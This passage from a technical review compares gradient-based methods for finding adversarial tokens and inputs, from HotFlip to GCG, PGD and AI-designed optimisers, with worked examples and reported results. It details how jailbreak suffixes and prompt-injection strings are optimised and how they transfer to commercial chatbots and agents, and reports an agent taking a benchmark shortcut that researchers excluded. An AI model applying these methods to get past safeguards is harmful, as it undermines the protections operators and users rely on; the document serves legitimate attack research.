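The line rule that Kolosnjaji and colleagues used on malware computes a forward distance *s*_b for each symbol, which is proportional to HotFlip's score. It keeps only the symbols with positive *s*_b, then picks the one closest to the line. HotFlip picks the symbol with the largest *s*_b, however far it is from the line.

An invented table shows how much this matters. The current symbol is *a*, and the attacker wants to minimise a loss that equals *y*² − *x* at the point (*x*, *y*). The gradient at *a* is (−1, 0), so the descent direction is (1, 0).

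| Symbol | Row of the table | HotFlip score | Distance from the line | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* (current) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *b* | (0.2, 0.3) | −0.2 | 0.3 | −0.11 |
| *c* | (1, 0.1) | −1 | 0.1 | −0.99 |
| *d* | (4, 3) | −4 | 3 | 5 |

The best symbol is *c*, but the rules disagree about which one to choose:

| Rule | Choice | True loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest row after a step of 0.2 | *a* | 0 |
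| Nearest row after a step of 0.4 | *b* | −0.11 |
| Line rule | *c* | −0.99 |
| HotFlip | *d* | 5 |

HotFlip goes wrong because *y*² is flat at *y* = 0, so the gradient at *a* does not include its effect. Each symbol's score is too low by exactly *y*², which is 0.01 for *c* and 9 for *d*. The line rule avoids *d* because distance from the line happens to measure what the score leaves out. But if the table also had a symbol at (0.01, 0), the line rule would choose it, and the loss would fall by only 0.01.

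Nearest-row rounding falls between keeping the current symbol and following HotFlip. After a step of length *t* in the descent direction, the squared distance from the moved vector to row *b* is

‖*m*_b − *m*ₐ‖² − 2*t s*_b + *t*²

The last term is the same for every symbol. Dropping it and dividing by 2*t* shows that rounding picks the symbol with the smallest value of

‖*m*_b − *m*ₐ‖² / (2*t*) − *s*_b

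This is HotFlip's score, up to scale, plus a penalty for distance from the current symbol. The penalty dominates when the step is short, so rounding keeps the current symbol. It becomes negligible when the step is very long, and rounding then makes the same choice as HotFlip.

In the example, rounding gives *a* for steps up to 0.325, *b* up to 0.55, *c* up to just under 4, and *d* beyond that. A step of 4 takes the vector to (4, 0), where the loss is −4. The nearest row is *d*, at a distance of 3, compared with 3.002 for *c*. The loss at *d* is 5, so the projection gap is 9. Most step lengths between 0 and 4 would have given *c*, the best symbol, but an attacker cannot determine the right range from the gradient.

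Another possible correction is to divide HotFlip's score by the distance between the two rows, which favours the symbol at the smallest angle to the descent direction. The corrected scores are −0.55 for *b*, −0.995 for *c* and −0.8 for *d*, so *c* is selected.

### Early attempts to round to words

Before HotFlip, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) used gradients to choose replacement words in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*. They attacked a network that labelled film reviews as positive or negative. Its dictionary had 10,000 words, each with a vector of 128 numbers. The gradient shows whether each number should rise or fall, and the attack chose the word whose differences from the original best matched those directions. It fooled the network on all 2,000 training reviews by changing an average of 9.18 words in reviews of about 71 words. But the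 network had learned those reviews perfectly and classified only 78.21 per cent of unseen ones correctly, so the result may not carry over to new text. The rule also ignored the sizes of the differences, so in the four-symbol example it could not choose between *b*, *c* and *d*, which all lie above and to the right of *a*.

Soon after HotFlip, Gong, Wang and colleagues published *Adversarial Texts with Gradient Methods* (2018), which rounded each perturbed vector to the nearest of about 2.2 million words. They measured the classifier's accuracy before and after rounding, a rare direct measurement of the loss from projection. On news stories from two topics, the classifier was right 98.54 per cent of the time. A max-norm step of 0.25 cut its accuracy on the vectors to 1.46 per cent, but rounding brought it back to 96.80 per cent. With a step of 0.40, accuracy after rounding was 64.95 per cent.

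*Adversarial Texts with Gradient Methods* also tests DeepFool, which looks for the shortest move that changes the classifier's answer and then goes somewhat further. On a five-topic set of stories, raising this overshoot setting from 20 to 50 left accuracy on the vectors near 11.6 per cent. Accuracy after rounding fell from 40.34 to 14.02 per cent, presumably because more of the vectors had moved far enough to round to a different word. The paper was withdrawn two days after it was posted, with a note that it "lacks some crucial details", so these figures are weak evidence on their own.

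*TextBugger* (2018) provides better evidence. It tested nearest-word rounding, with both a max-norm step and DeepFool, on three classifiers of film reviews. These attacks succeeded in 23.9 to 41.1 per cent of cases, while randomly changing a tenth of the words succeeded in at most 2.7 per cent. TextBugger's own white-box attack, which makes small edits to the most important words, succeeded in 80.2 to 95.2 per cent. Part of this advantage may come from misspellings, which an attack that can only round to words in the table cannot use.

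### Results on news stories and film reviews

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip against their news classifier on a tenth of its 7,600 test stories. The attack could change up to 10 per cent of a story's characters. They counted it as successful only if the classifier gave a wrong label with confidence at or above a chosen threshold. With beam search, the attack succeeded on more than 90 per cent of the stories even when the threshold was 0.9. The greedy version did worse, especially at high thresholds.

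At a confidence of 0.5, the attack changed an average of 4.18 per cent of the characters, or about eight in a 200-character story. Around 80 per cent of the changes were replacements, and deletions were twice as common as insertions.

To avoid changing a story's meaning, the attack could alter a word only if the result was not another word in the vocabulary. To check that people could still understand the altered stories, Ebrahimi and colleagues asked crowd workers to sort 300 original and 300 altered stories by subject. Their median accuracy was 87.49 per cent on the original stories and 85.71 per cent on the altered ones.

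Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest that character-based models are especially easy to mislead because they compute a vector for any string of letters. Each misspelling therefore gets its own vector, which may resemble that of an unrelated word, whereas a model that reads whole words usually gives all unknown words the same vector. In the examples they list, changing one character moved a word's vector so far that the original word was no longer among its five nearest neighbours.

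HotFlip also attacks a classifier that reads whole words and labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Swapping a word can easily change the correct label, since replacing "good" with "bad" reverses the meaning of a review. HotFlip therefore allows a swap only if the two words are the same part of speech and their vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.8. (Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors, and is 1 when they point the same way.) It also leaves very common words such as "the" unchanged and rules out swaps between forms of the same word.

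Under these rules, HotFlip produced only 41 successful examples with one or two swaps, 2 per cent of the sentences that the classifier had labelled correctly. Some replaced a positive word with an even more positive one in a very negative review. The number is probably low more because the rules allowed few swaps than because the gradient estimates were bad. Ebrahimi and colleagues report no word-level attack without the rules, so the experiment cannot separate the two causes.

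### Checking the estimate

*ADAPT* (2026), a method for finding prompts that activate chosen features inside a language model, calls the gradient's ability to predict the effect of a swap an "operative assumption". The usual safeguard against a wrong prediction is to run the model on a shortlist of swaps, as in the attack on Magika. In the four-symbol example, a shortlist of two would contain *d* and *c*, and measuring their losses would show that *c* is better.

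Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019), in *White-to-Black*, measured the benefits and drawbacks of this check. They attacked a classifier of toxic comments with ordinary HotFlip and with HotFlip+, which uses gradients to discard weak candidates and then runs the classifier on many of the rest. The table shows the average number of characters each attack had to replace. The third column excludes the roughly 15 per cent of comments that consist mostly of repeated swear words.

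| Attack | Replacements, all comments | Replacements, without repetitive comments | Time per comment (greedy = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 56.0 | 24.57 | not given |
| HotFlip, greedy | 13.8 | 2.24 | 1 |
| HotFlip, beam of 5 | 4.6 | 2.18 | 1.2 |
| HotFlip, beam of 10 | 4.5 | 2.16 | 2.3 |
| HotFlip+ | 3.2 | 1.66 | 6.5 |

Beam search helped a lot with the repetitive comments but hardly at all with the ordinary ones. Exact measurement helped with both, and reduced the number of replacements by about a quarter even in the ordinary comments. So for short attacks, a wider beam did little to make up for errors in the gradient estimate. But HotFlip+ took almost three times as long per comment as HotFlip with a beam of ten.

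Li and colleagues studied a version of HotFlip that attacks search systems that rank passages by the dot product of the query's vector and each passage's vector. The attack creates passages that rank highly for many queries. It picks a random position in a passage, uses the gradient to shortlist 100 replacement tokens, and measures how each affects the ranking score. It keeps the best token if it improves the score.

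The original program took about four hours to make one 50-token passage, mostly because it computed a gradient for every query-passage pair. Li and colleagues cut this to 15 minutes by replacing each batch of queries with its average vector. This introduces no error within a batch, because the average of the queries' dot products with a passage equals the dot product of the average query with that passage.

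The attack's success depended heavily on the target system. At least one of ten planted passages appeared in the top 20 results for 96.9 per cent of test questions on one system, Contriever, but for only 2.9 per cent on another, DPR-nq. Passages made for one system also worked poorly on others.

Another remedy is to consider only nearby symbols, for which the estimate is more reliable. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, look for glitch tokens, which make a language model malfunction, for instance by failing to repeat them when asked, and they do so by searching for tokens that leave the model very uncertain about what to write next. They argue that earlier attacks had to test large batches of candidates because they applied the Taylor approximation to tokens far from the current one. GlitchMiner scores only the 32 tokens whose rows are nearest to the current token's row, measures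 the model's uncertainty exactly for the eight with the best scores, and moves to the best of those.

If the four-symbol example allowed only the two nearest neighbours of *a*, the choice would be between *b* and *c*, and *c* would have the better HotFlip score. The restriction could also exclude a better symbol that is farther away, although a search that moves in small steps may eventually reach it. In tests on ten language models, GlitchMiner's first 1,000 candidates included an average of 612 glitch tokens, 10.5 per cent more than the best earlier methods found. Those methods looked for unusual patterns in the embedding table instead of following a gradient, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from staying close to the current token.

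## Finding tokens for language models

HotFlip attacked classifiers and succeeded when they gave the wrong label. An attacker usually wants a language model to write a particular text, and must choose each input token from a vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. Researchers have taken two approaches. One uses the gradient to shortlist token swaps, then runs the model on some of them to measure their actual effect. The other optimizes continuous vectors that stand in for the tokens, and converts them to real tokens during the optimization.

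Both approaches usually minimise the same loss. A language model reads a string of tokens *x* and gives a probability for each possible next token. If the attacker wants the model to write the tokens *t*₁ to *t*_H, the loss is

*L*(*x*) = −Σᵢ log *p*(*t*ᵢ | *x*, *t*₁, …, *t*ᵢ₋₁)

The loss is zero if the model gives the target a probability of one. If it gives each of ten target tokens a probability of one half, the loss is about 6.9, or 0.69 per token.

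### From universal triggers to AutoPrompt

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019), Wallace, Feng and colleagues searched for universal triggers, short strings of tokens that push a model towards a chosen output when added to any input from a dataset. Their search starts with a string that repeats a common word. It adds the string to a batch of examples, averages the gradient over the batch, and computes HotFlip's swap score for every token in the vocabulary. Then, at each position from left to right, it runs the model on the batch with several of the best-scoring tokens and keeps the strings with the lowest measured loss, whereas HotFlip's beam search ranked strings by adding up estimates.

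Adding three words to positive film reviews cut one classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2 to 29.1 per cent. Wallace and colleagues also tried projected gradient descent, a continuous method, but found that the swap score converged faster.

*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used a similar search to find out what information a language model already contains. The models fill in a blank in a text, and AutoPrompt looks for extra tokens that make the right answer more likely. It computes the swap scores for one position, shortlists the best *k* tokens, runs the model with each of them and keeps the best. Making the shortlist takes about one forward and one backward pass, and testing the candidates takes *k* more forward passes.

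The model RoBERTa classified film reviews as positive or negative with 91.4 per cent accuracy using the tokens that AutoPrompt found, compared with 85.2 per cent using a prompt the researchers wrote by hand.

### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) automated the search for jailbreaks with a method called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). GCG changes only a suffix, a string of tokens placed after the user's request. It looks for a suffix that makes the model likely to begin its reply by agreeing to help, because a model that starts this way tends to comply.

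Each step of GCG has four parts:

1. Compute the gradient for the one-hot vector at every position in the suffix, and list the *k* most promising tokens for each position.
2. Draw *B* swaps at random from these lists. Each swap changes one token.
3. Run the model on each of the *B* altered suffixes and measure its loss.
4. Make the swap with the lowest measured loss.

Zou and colleagues used a suffix of 20 tokens, with *k* = 256 and *B* = 512. The lists then contain 5,120 swaps, and each step evaluates about a tenth of them. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which gives 640,000 possible single-token swaps, so each step evaluates less than 0.1 per cent of the possible swaps.

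AutoPrompt differs from GCG mainly in choosing one position before it compares tokens. Zou and colleagues tested both with the same *k* and *B*, alongside two continuous methods, PEZ and GBDA. In one task, the model had to write an exact string. In another, a single suffix had to work on 100 requests not used in the optimisation. The table shows the percentage of successes.

| Method | Exact string, Vicuna 7B | Exact string, Llama 2 7B | New requests, Vicuna 7B | New requests, Llama 2 7B |
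|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| PEZ | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| AutoPrompt | 25 | 3 | 98 | 35 |
| GCG | 88 | 57 | 98 | 84 |

Comparing swaps across all positions made no difference on the easiest task but a large difference on the others. Part of GCG's advantage may be that it measured more different candidates. With one position and a list of 256 tokens, AutoPrompt's 512 measurements can cover at most 256 different swaps.

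### What exact measurement repairs, and what it costs

GCG can tolerate a much less accurate gradient ranking than HotFlip, because it needs only one good swap among those it measures, while HotFlip relies on its top-ranked swap. If 1 per cent of the listed swaps would lower the loss, the chance that a random sample of *B* swaps includes at least one of them is about 1 − 0.99^*B*, which is 99.4 per cent for 512 swaps and 47 per cent for 64.

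Measuring the loss of candidate swaps cannot recover a token that the gradient-based shortlist excluded, or find two swaps that help only in combination. GCG makes the best measured swap even if every sampled swap raises the loss, so the loss can increase from one step to the next.

GCG is slow because it has to run the model so many times. With 512 candidates per step and 500 steps, it evaluates 256,000 suffixes for one request. Choosing swaps by the gradient alone would take 500 forward and 500 backward passes. *Faster-GCG* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024, revised 2026) reports that GCG with these settings takes 49 minutes per request on Llama 2 7B.

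Li and colleagues also checked how well the gradient ranks the tokens on GCG's lists. They compared the predicted and actual changes in the loss using a concordance coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. The coefficient was 0.044, so the order within a list carries almost no information. The gradient may still be useful for choosing which tokens go on a list, because the comparison covers only tokens with good predicted scores and leaves out the tens of thousands that the gradient rejected.

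Their remedy is to penalise tokens whose rows are far from the current token's row:

corrected score = *m*_b · *v* + *λ*‖*m*_b − *m*ₐ‖

Here *v* is the gradient, low scores are better, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. Rounding to the nearest row includes a similar penalty, but with the squared distance. With the correction, the concordance rose to 0.285. In the published algorithm, the penalty only reorders lists chosen using the uncorrected gradient, so a nearby token that missed the list still cannot be selected.

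Faster-GCG makes two more changes. It samples more often from the top of each list, and it keeps a record of the suffixes it has measured, because about 6 per cent of GCG's measurements were repeats. In a test on Llama 2 7B, plain GCG gave a loss of 0.350. Adding the penalty and both of these changes lowered the loss to 0.268, but adding the penalty and the new sampling without the record raised it to 0.563. The record matters more than GCG's 6 per cent repeat rate would suggest, presumably because a search that concentrates on fewer candidates returns to the same ones more often, much as the line rule sometimes cycled through the same bytes in the malware experiments.

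Faster-GCG with 64 candidates per step did about as well on Llama 2 7B as GCG with 512, and took 7 minutes instead of 49.

### PEZ: rounding before every evaluation

Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, introduced PEZ, a continuous method that never runs the model on anything but real tokens. As *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) explains, PEZ keeps a continuous vector for each position and projects it onto the token vocabulary in every forward pass. If *z* is the continuous vector, each step is

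*p* = the row nearest to *z*

*z* ← *z* − *ε*∇*L*(*p*)

PEZ computes the gradient at the real token *p* but uses it to update *z*. Small updates can therefore accumulate until *z* is closer to another token's embedding. Updates also accumulate this way in Kreuk and colleagues' attack on malware detectors, but PEZ differs in computing every gradient at a real token.

Suppose an invented vocabulary has two tokens, whose vectors are the single numbers 0 and 1, and the loss is (*z* − 0.6)². At token 0 the gradient is −1.2, so with *ε* = 0.1 each step adds 0.12 to *z*. Starting from 0, *z* reaches 0.6 after five steps, and the nearest token is now 1. The gradient there is 0.8, so the next two steps take *z* back to 0.52 and then 0.44, where the nearest token is 0 again. PEZ keeps alternating between token 0, with a loss of 0.36, and token 1, with a loss of 0.16, so the attacker must keep a record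 of the best result.

In a real prompt, all the vectors move at once, and several tokens may change in the same step. Each position's gradient describes the effect of a small change with the other tokens held fixed, so it may be a poor guide when they change too. This could be one reason PEZ did poorly against Vicuna and Llama 2. Zou and colleagues ran 16 PEZ searches for each target string and kept the best, but none produced the string exactly.

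### GBDA: sampling from a softened distribution

Another continuous approach replaces each token with a set of weights over the whole vocabulary. The model then reads a weighted average of the rows of the embedding table, and the gradient shows which weights to raise. Guo and colleagues took this approach in 2021 with GBDA, short for gradient-based distributional attack. For each position, GBDA stores a number *θ*_b for every token *b*. It adds random noise *g*_b to each number, drawn from a bell-like distribution called the Gumbel distribution, and turns the results into weights:

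*w*_b = exp((*θ*_b + *g*_b)/*T*) / Σ_c exp((*θ*_c + *g*_c)/*T*)

The temperature *T* controls how evenly the weights are spread. All tokens get similar weights when *T* is large, but nearly all the weight falls on one token when *T* is close to zero, so the model's input is close to a real prompt.

Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, point out a weakness of GBDA. Each sample may be close to a single token, but GBDA doesn't force different samples to be close to the same one. If two tokens are equally likely at each of 20 positions, GBDA has only narrowed the search to 2²⁰ prompts, about a million, and a low average loss over them does not show which is best.

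### One step of projected gradient descent

Geisler and colleagues' own method, projected gradient descent (PGD), also keeps weights over tokens but doesn't add random noise. The weights at each position must be at least zero and sum to one. For a vocabulary of three tokens, the allowed weights form a triangle with a token at each corner. The projection in the method's name moves the weights back into this allowed set. A separate step turns the weights into a token.

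A step begins with ordinary gradient descent on the weights, which gives new values *s*_b. These may be negative or fail to sum to one. PGD replaces them with the nearest allowed weights:

*p*_b = max(*s*_b − *ψ*, 0)

where *ψ* is the number that makes the weights sum to one. This tends to set many weights to exactly zero.

PGD then limits how widely the remaining weights are spread. It measures the spread as 1 − Σ*p*_b², which is 0 when one token has all the weight and 1 − 1/*n* when *n* tokens share it equally. If the spread exceeds a set limit, PGD moves the weights directly away from the point where all the remaining tokens have equal weight, until the spread equals the limit. If this makes any weight negative, it repeats the previous operation.

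Finally, PGD picks the token with the largest weight at each position, measures the loss of the resulting prompt, and saves the prompt if it is the best so far. The next step continues from the weights, not from the chosen tokens.

Here is one step for a single position with three possible tokens. The weights start at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the gradient is (−2, −1, 3), the step size is 0.1, and the limit on the spread is 0.32.

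| Stage | A | B | C | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| After the gradient step | 0.7 | 0.4 | −0.1 | |
| After returning to allowed weights (*ψ* = 0.05) | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.455 |
| After limiting the spread | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Token tested | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Token C has dropped out, but it can return, because the gradient has an entry for every token, including those with zero weight.

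The paper's printed algorithm reverses the comparison with the limit. Followed literally, it would leave widely spread weights alone and spread concentrated ones further. The intended effect is clearly the opposite, because the text describes the operation as a way to reduce the error from using weights in place of tokens. Concentrating the weights is also the only change that can make one of them negative and so require a correction.

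For one example prompt on Falcon 7B Instruct, PGD reduced the number of tokens with nonzero weight from about 65,000 to about 10 per position. But the limit on the spread seems to have contributed little to the final result. On Vicuna 7B, the average loss was 0.085 without it and 0.078 with it, with standard errors of about 0.01. Geisler and colleagues attribute most of the improvement over GBDA to adjusting the weights directly instead of using noisy samples. They also note that PGD can take many steps to find a better prompt, and that good real tokens appear much harder to find than good weights.

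### The 2024 comparison on Vicuna 7B

Geisler and colleagues compared three methods on 100 prompts, using one graphics processor.

| Method | Success after 60 seconds | Steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 87% | 28.2 |
| GCG | 83% | 0.3 |
| GBDA | 40% | 29.3 |

This was the first good evidence that a continuous method could match GCG on language models, though PGD's lead was only four prompts in 100. Geisler and colleagues ran PGD on 25 prompts in parallel and divided the total time by 25, so a reported time of 60 seconds means that the batch ran for 25 minutes. An attacker with a single prompt would not get the full speedup.

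GCG completed only about 18 steps in its 60 seconds, whereas Zou and colleagues allowed 500. It still succeeded 83 per cent of the time, which suggests that Vicuna was an easy target. Geisler and colleagues also tuned PGD's settings on Vicuna with 50 of the prompts, which may have favoured PGD.

Such results depend heavily on the set-up. Zou and colleagues had recorded a 4 per cent success rate for GBDA on individual requests to Vicuna 7B, a tenth of the rate that Geisler and colleagues measured. The two teams used different settings and may have judged success differently.

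### Comparisons at equal compute

*Claudini* (2026) makes a much broader comparison, covering 33 published methods. Each method must find 15 input tokens that make the model write a random string of ten tokens. Random targets prevent a method from relying on tricks specific to jailbreaks, such as giving extra weight to the first word of an agreeable reply. Every method gets the same budget of 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. The table shows the average loss on five open-weight models with between 2 and 8 billion parameters. AI agents designed the method in the last row.

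| Method | Type | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Random search (PRS) | no gradient | 12.33 |
| PEZ | continuous | 11.21 |
| GBDA | continuous | 11.01 |
| AutoPrompt | swaps | 9.24 |
| Universal triggers | swaps | 8.23 |
| PGD | continuous | 4.44 |
| GCG | swaps | 4.43 |
| GCG with tuned settings | swaps | 3.26 |
| I-GCG with tuned settings | swaps | 2.51 |
| Claude v82 | continuous | 1.85 |

GCG and PGD perform equally well, so PGD's advantage in 2024 may have come from running efficiently in parallel rather than from needing less computation. GCG does much better than random search, so the gradient helps a great deal, even though the concordance within GCG's lists is poor. Tuning GCG's settings improved its performance by more than the difference between many of the methods.

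PEZ and GBDA did very badly on Llama 2, with losses of 10.9 and 12.2. If these figures are averages per token, as their size suggests, both are worse than the loss of 10.4 that would come from assigning equal probability to all 32,000 of the model's tokens.

Faster-GCG also did much worse than plain GCG, with an average loss of about 10.8. This contradicts Li and colleagues' results for jailbreaks. *Claudini* cites the 2024 version of their paper, and the later revision may have improved the method. The weight on distance may also need adjusting for each model, since embedding tables differ in scale. On Gemma 2 2B, one of the five models, Faster-GCG's loss was only 3.9.

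### Optimisers designed by AI

Claude v82 came from an experiment in which AI agents did the research. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 had access to the code and results of the published methods. In each of about 100 rounds, it proposed a new method, implemented it, tested it and used the result to plan the next attempt. For comparison, the researchers used a standard program to tune the settings of 25 of the published methods, with 100 trials for each.

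The agent's best methods mostly combined known ideas. Claude v82 builds on ADC, a continuous method that adjusts weights over tokens and gradually concentrates them on fewer tokens. The agent added gradient rescaling inside the model, a technique from a GCG variant, then tuned the settings through dozens of versions. Its best loss on the training targets was 2.12 when it started with only GCG and an internet connection, compared with 0.12 when it had the full library.

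The results behind the average in the table differ widely between models. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the loss fell from 7.62 with GCG to 0.27 with Claude v82. On Llama 2 7B, the loss with Claude v82 was 4.49, slightly worse than plain GCG at 4.15 and much worse than tuned GCG at 3.05, even though the agent had used Llama 2 during development. The comparison with the tuned methods also favours the agent somewhat, because the agent worked on three models and the tuning program worked on only one.

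Another agent, based on GPT-5.5, noticed that the 15 input tokens leave enough room for the ten target tokens, so it started the search from the target itself. On Qwen 2.5 7B this gave a loss of 0.04, lower than any real optimiser achieved. The researchers excluded this result because it does not measure how well a method searches. But it proves that excellent tokens existed, so GCG's loss of 7.62 on the same model was a failure to find them.

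The agents' methods also worked on a different task, prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a language model reads while doing something else. The researchers tested them on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist this attack. The best of the new methods succeeded in all 50 tests, and the best of the tuned methods from the literature succeeded in 82 per cent. Each method searched for new tokens on this model, so the results show that the search procedure carries over to a new model, but they don't show that any particular string does.

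### Recovering prompts for image generators

The same methods can be used harmlessly to find a prompt that would make an image generator produce a given picture. Measuring a prompt's effect directly would require generating images, at least 512 per step for GCG. In *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models*, Williams, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) therefore used CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches a picture. They ran PEZ, GCG and random search for 3,000 steps each, and also tested AutoDAN, which builds a prompt one token at a time. They compared the resulting prompts with those from BLIP-2, which captions images, and PRISM, which has a language model revise a prompt repeatedly.

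The token optimisers were good at raising the CLIP score. But when Williams and colleagues generated new images from the prompts, PRISM's prompts gave the images most similar to the originals, and ordinary captions often did better than the optimised tokens too. The optimisers had found real tokens that scored well, so the main problem was that the CLIP score was a poor substitute for image similarity, rather than the conversion from vectors. Jailbreak searches run a similar risk, because their loss covers only the opening words of a reply.

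Random search usually tries random points close to the current one, but a point close to a token's vector nearly always rounds back to the same token. Williams and colleagues therefore replaced whole tokens at random.

### Recovering text from gradients

Continuous and discrete searches can also alternate. *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2024) studied a privacy attack on federated learning, in which several organisations train a model together by sharing gradients instead of their data. The attacker looks for text that would have produced the shared gradients.

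Gradient descent on the vectors recovers many of the right tokens but often gets their order wrong, because the tokens affect the gradients much more than their positions do. Feng and colleagues therefore alternate gradient descent with a beam search that rearranges the tokens, starting each from the other's result. Their method recovered up to 92.9 per cent of the private text.

### Strengthening a safety instruction

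Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2026), in *The Safety Operator*, used vectors and tokens to make a language model safer. Chatbots often receive a hidden instruction from their operator to refuse dangerous requests. The researchers measured how strongly such an instruction affects the model by comparing its internal activations at the end of a user's request, with the instruction (*A*_safe) and without it (*A*_clean):

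*λ* = (*A*_safe · *A*_clean) / ‖*A*_clean‖²

If the instruction has no effect, *λ* is 1. To make the model stricter only on harmful requests, the loss rewards a high *λ* for those requests and a *λ* close to 1 for harmless ones.

The test used Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google. With the original instruction, the model complied with 13.81 per cent of harmful requests and refused 19.59 per cent of harmless ones. The table shows how the best result of each type changed these rates, in percentage points.

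| What the search changed | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| The whole instruction, as vectors | −3.86 | −4.04 |
| An added suffix, as tokens found with GCG | −2.81 | −3.59 |
| An added suffix, as vectors | −4.68 | +1.33 |

The first two rows are only weak evidence in favour of vectors, because their 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap widely. The vector search could also change the entire instruction, while the token search could only add to it. The two suffix versions are a closer match. The vector suffix reduced harmful answers more but slightly increased unnecessary refusals, and no version of the vector suffix improved both rates during the search. Being able to use any vector therefore did not guarantee a better result, perhaps because the loss measures the model's behaviour only indirectly. Dherin and colleagues did not convert the vectors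 to tokens, so the differences between the rows are not projection gaps.

### Do the same tokens work on other models?

A black-box attacker may be able to find tokens on an open-weight model and try them on another model. Tokens are better suited to this than vectors because two models with different embedding tables can take the same text as input, whereas a vector from one table has no meaning in the other. If the models share a vocabulary, their gradients for the one-hot vectors each have one entry per token, so an attacker can also add the gradients together and search for a suffix that works on both models.

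Wallace and colleagues found that triggers transferred well between classifiers that predict whether one sentence follows from another. They used the gradients of two classifiers to find single words that caused errors on pairs where the second sentence does follow from the first. These words lowered the two classifiers' accuracy by an average of 89 percentage points, and a third classifier's by 90. All three were trained on the same dataset, and many of the words matched known biases in it, so the classifiers had probably learned the same biases.

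Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on the open-weight models Vicuna and Guanaco, then tried them on commercial chatbots with 388 harmful requests and reported that they transferred. In the last column, an attack counts as a success if any one of several suffixes worked.

| Model | Request alone | With one suffix | With any of several suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
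| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

"Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" suggests that GPT models were vulnerable because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's replies. Longer optimisation did not always help. In one run, transfer improved during the first half and then declined while the loss on the source models kept falling, which suggests that the suffix had overfitted to those models.

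Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested whether adversarial tokens transfer among 13 open-weight models and found that transfer was inconsistent. Models whose safety training used comparisons between better and worse replies were extremely hard to jailbreak, even with tokens optimised directly on them, while models trained only to imitate example replies were highly vulnerable. A failed transfer can therefore mean that the target resists such tokens in general, not just those optimised on another model.

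*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) studied attacks on AI agents that handle tasks such as email, banking and travel bookings. Attacks optimised on one model often worked on that model for tasks not used in the optimisation. But attacks optimised on small open-weight models did not transfer to GPT-5.

Hofer and colleagues also tested TAP, in which one language model writes the injected text and revises it in response to the target's behaviour. TAP works with ordinary text, so it has no vectors to convert and can be used directly on a commercial model. On Qwen3-4B, it succeeded in 45.2 per cent of cases, compared with 24.1 per cent for GCG. On GPT-5, it succeeded in about 5 per cent. Hofer and colleagues attribute GCG's weaker results to unstable optimisation when the computing budget is limited.

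## Why a good vector often gives a poor input

An attack that ends with poor symbols may have missed better ones, or better ones may not exist. The projection gap does not distinguish these cases, because it measures only the change in the attack's own loss from before projection to after. Telling them apart also requires the lowest loss that any vectors can reach and the lowest loss that any symbols can reach.

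### Splitting the projection gap

Suppose an attack finds the vectors *z* and converts them to the symbols *s*. Let *z*\* be the vectors with the lowest possible loss, and *s*\* the symbols with the lowest possible loss for an input of the same length. Adding and subtracting *L*(*s*\*), then *L*(*z*\*), gives

projection gap = *L*(*s*) − *L*(*z*)

= [*L*(*s*) − *L*(*s*\*)] + [*L*(*s*\*) − *L*(*z*)]

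= [*L*(*s*) − *L*(*s*\*)] + [*L*(*s*\*) − *L*(*z*\*)] − [*L*(*z*) − *L*(*z*\*)]

The brackets in the last line are, in order, the search gap, the relaxation gap and the shortfall of the continuous search, which is how far its result is from the continuous optimum. None of them can be negative, because the rows of the table are vectors, so the best vectors do at least as well as the best symbols. The relaxation gap depends on the model, the loss and the length of the input, but not on the attack.

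The minus sign makes the projection gap a poor measure of an attack. In the first invented table of this report, the loss was the squared distance from the point (1, 1), and the best symbol was B, with a loss of 1.25. Here are three attacks that start at A, where the loss is 2, and round to the nearest row:

| Vector found | Its loss | Symbol after rounding | Search gap | Relaxation gap | Shortfall | Projection gap |
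|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | B | 0 | 1.25 | 0 | 1.25 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | A | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| (0.1, 0.1) | 1.62 | A | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.62 | 0.38 |

The last attack has the smallest projection gap because it barely moved. Its final symbol is the one it started with.

The best symbols for a real input are usually unknown, but *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* studies an exception. An attacker has GPT-2's hidden states for a ten-token text and tries to recover the text. The loss is the mean squared difference between those states and the states a guess produces, so the original tokens reduce it to practically zero. The relaxation gap is therefore zero too, and any wrong token is a failure of the search.

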